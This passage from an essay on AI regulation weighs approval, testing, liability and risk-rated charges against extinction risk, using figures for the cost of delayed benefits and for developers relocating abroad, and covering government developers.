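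In the proposed solution, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome whatever the developer believes.

An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), was less favourable to regulators. It found that approval or testing alone was not enough, but cheap mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. Liability would add nothing to that combination if the harm were extinction.

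The newer result depends on being able to withdraw a system that turns out to be harmful. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period carries no weight. Testing on users is then pointless because the results come too late, and the regulator can only allow the system or refuse it. Their main objection to an advance tax also no longer applies, because it concerned how much developers value those results. The only remaining problem with the tax is that the developer slightly misjudges the harm to itself, an error that would be negligible if eight billion other people shared the danger. So for a system that could cause extinction as soon as anyone used it, the model gives almost no reason to prefer approval to a well-measured charge. The case for approval is much stronger when developers can test a system somewhere it cannot do irreversible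 damage.

### Lost benefits and companies that leave

Delaying a useful AI system also harms people. If the system would prevent a million deaths a year, a one-year delay would cost $10 trillion at $10 million per life. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000. The threat of a stricter law can also discourage useful work before the law takes effect. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. However, patents are a rough measure of lost benefits, and that threat came from lawsuits rather than safety rules.

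Companies may also move abroad. Weil warns that strong liability laws in one country could drive AI development to countries with weaker ones, and says the same of most domestic AI regulation. The more a company would lose by staying, the more reason it has to leave. A developer that expected to earn $50 billion would pay $1.36 billion to obey a rule requiring proper care, or $1.46 billion under the risk-rated charge, but it would lose the whole $50 billion under a ban. If a ban drove it to a country with no rules, and its owners spent only the $230 million on safety that self-preservation justified, the risk of extinction would be 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 800 million at home under the rule or the charge. A ban in one country could therefore be worse than no ban if many companies could leave.

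A country could bar a foreign developer from selling its products there, but a system can cause a catastrophe before anyone sells it. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments, since a foreign developer may have few assets where the harm occurs. Similar treaties could help governments collect fines for unsafe conduct, provided the developer's own government agreed the conduct was unsafe.

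Charges would do little if the developer were a government. Weil argues that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones, so the threat of damages would hardly influence them. A charge has the same weakness, because a ministry that paid $80 billion to its own treasury would leave the government no poorer. A law forbidding the ministry to train a dangerous system would at least hold officials accountable if they broke it.
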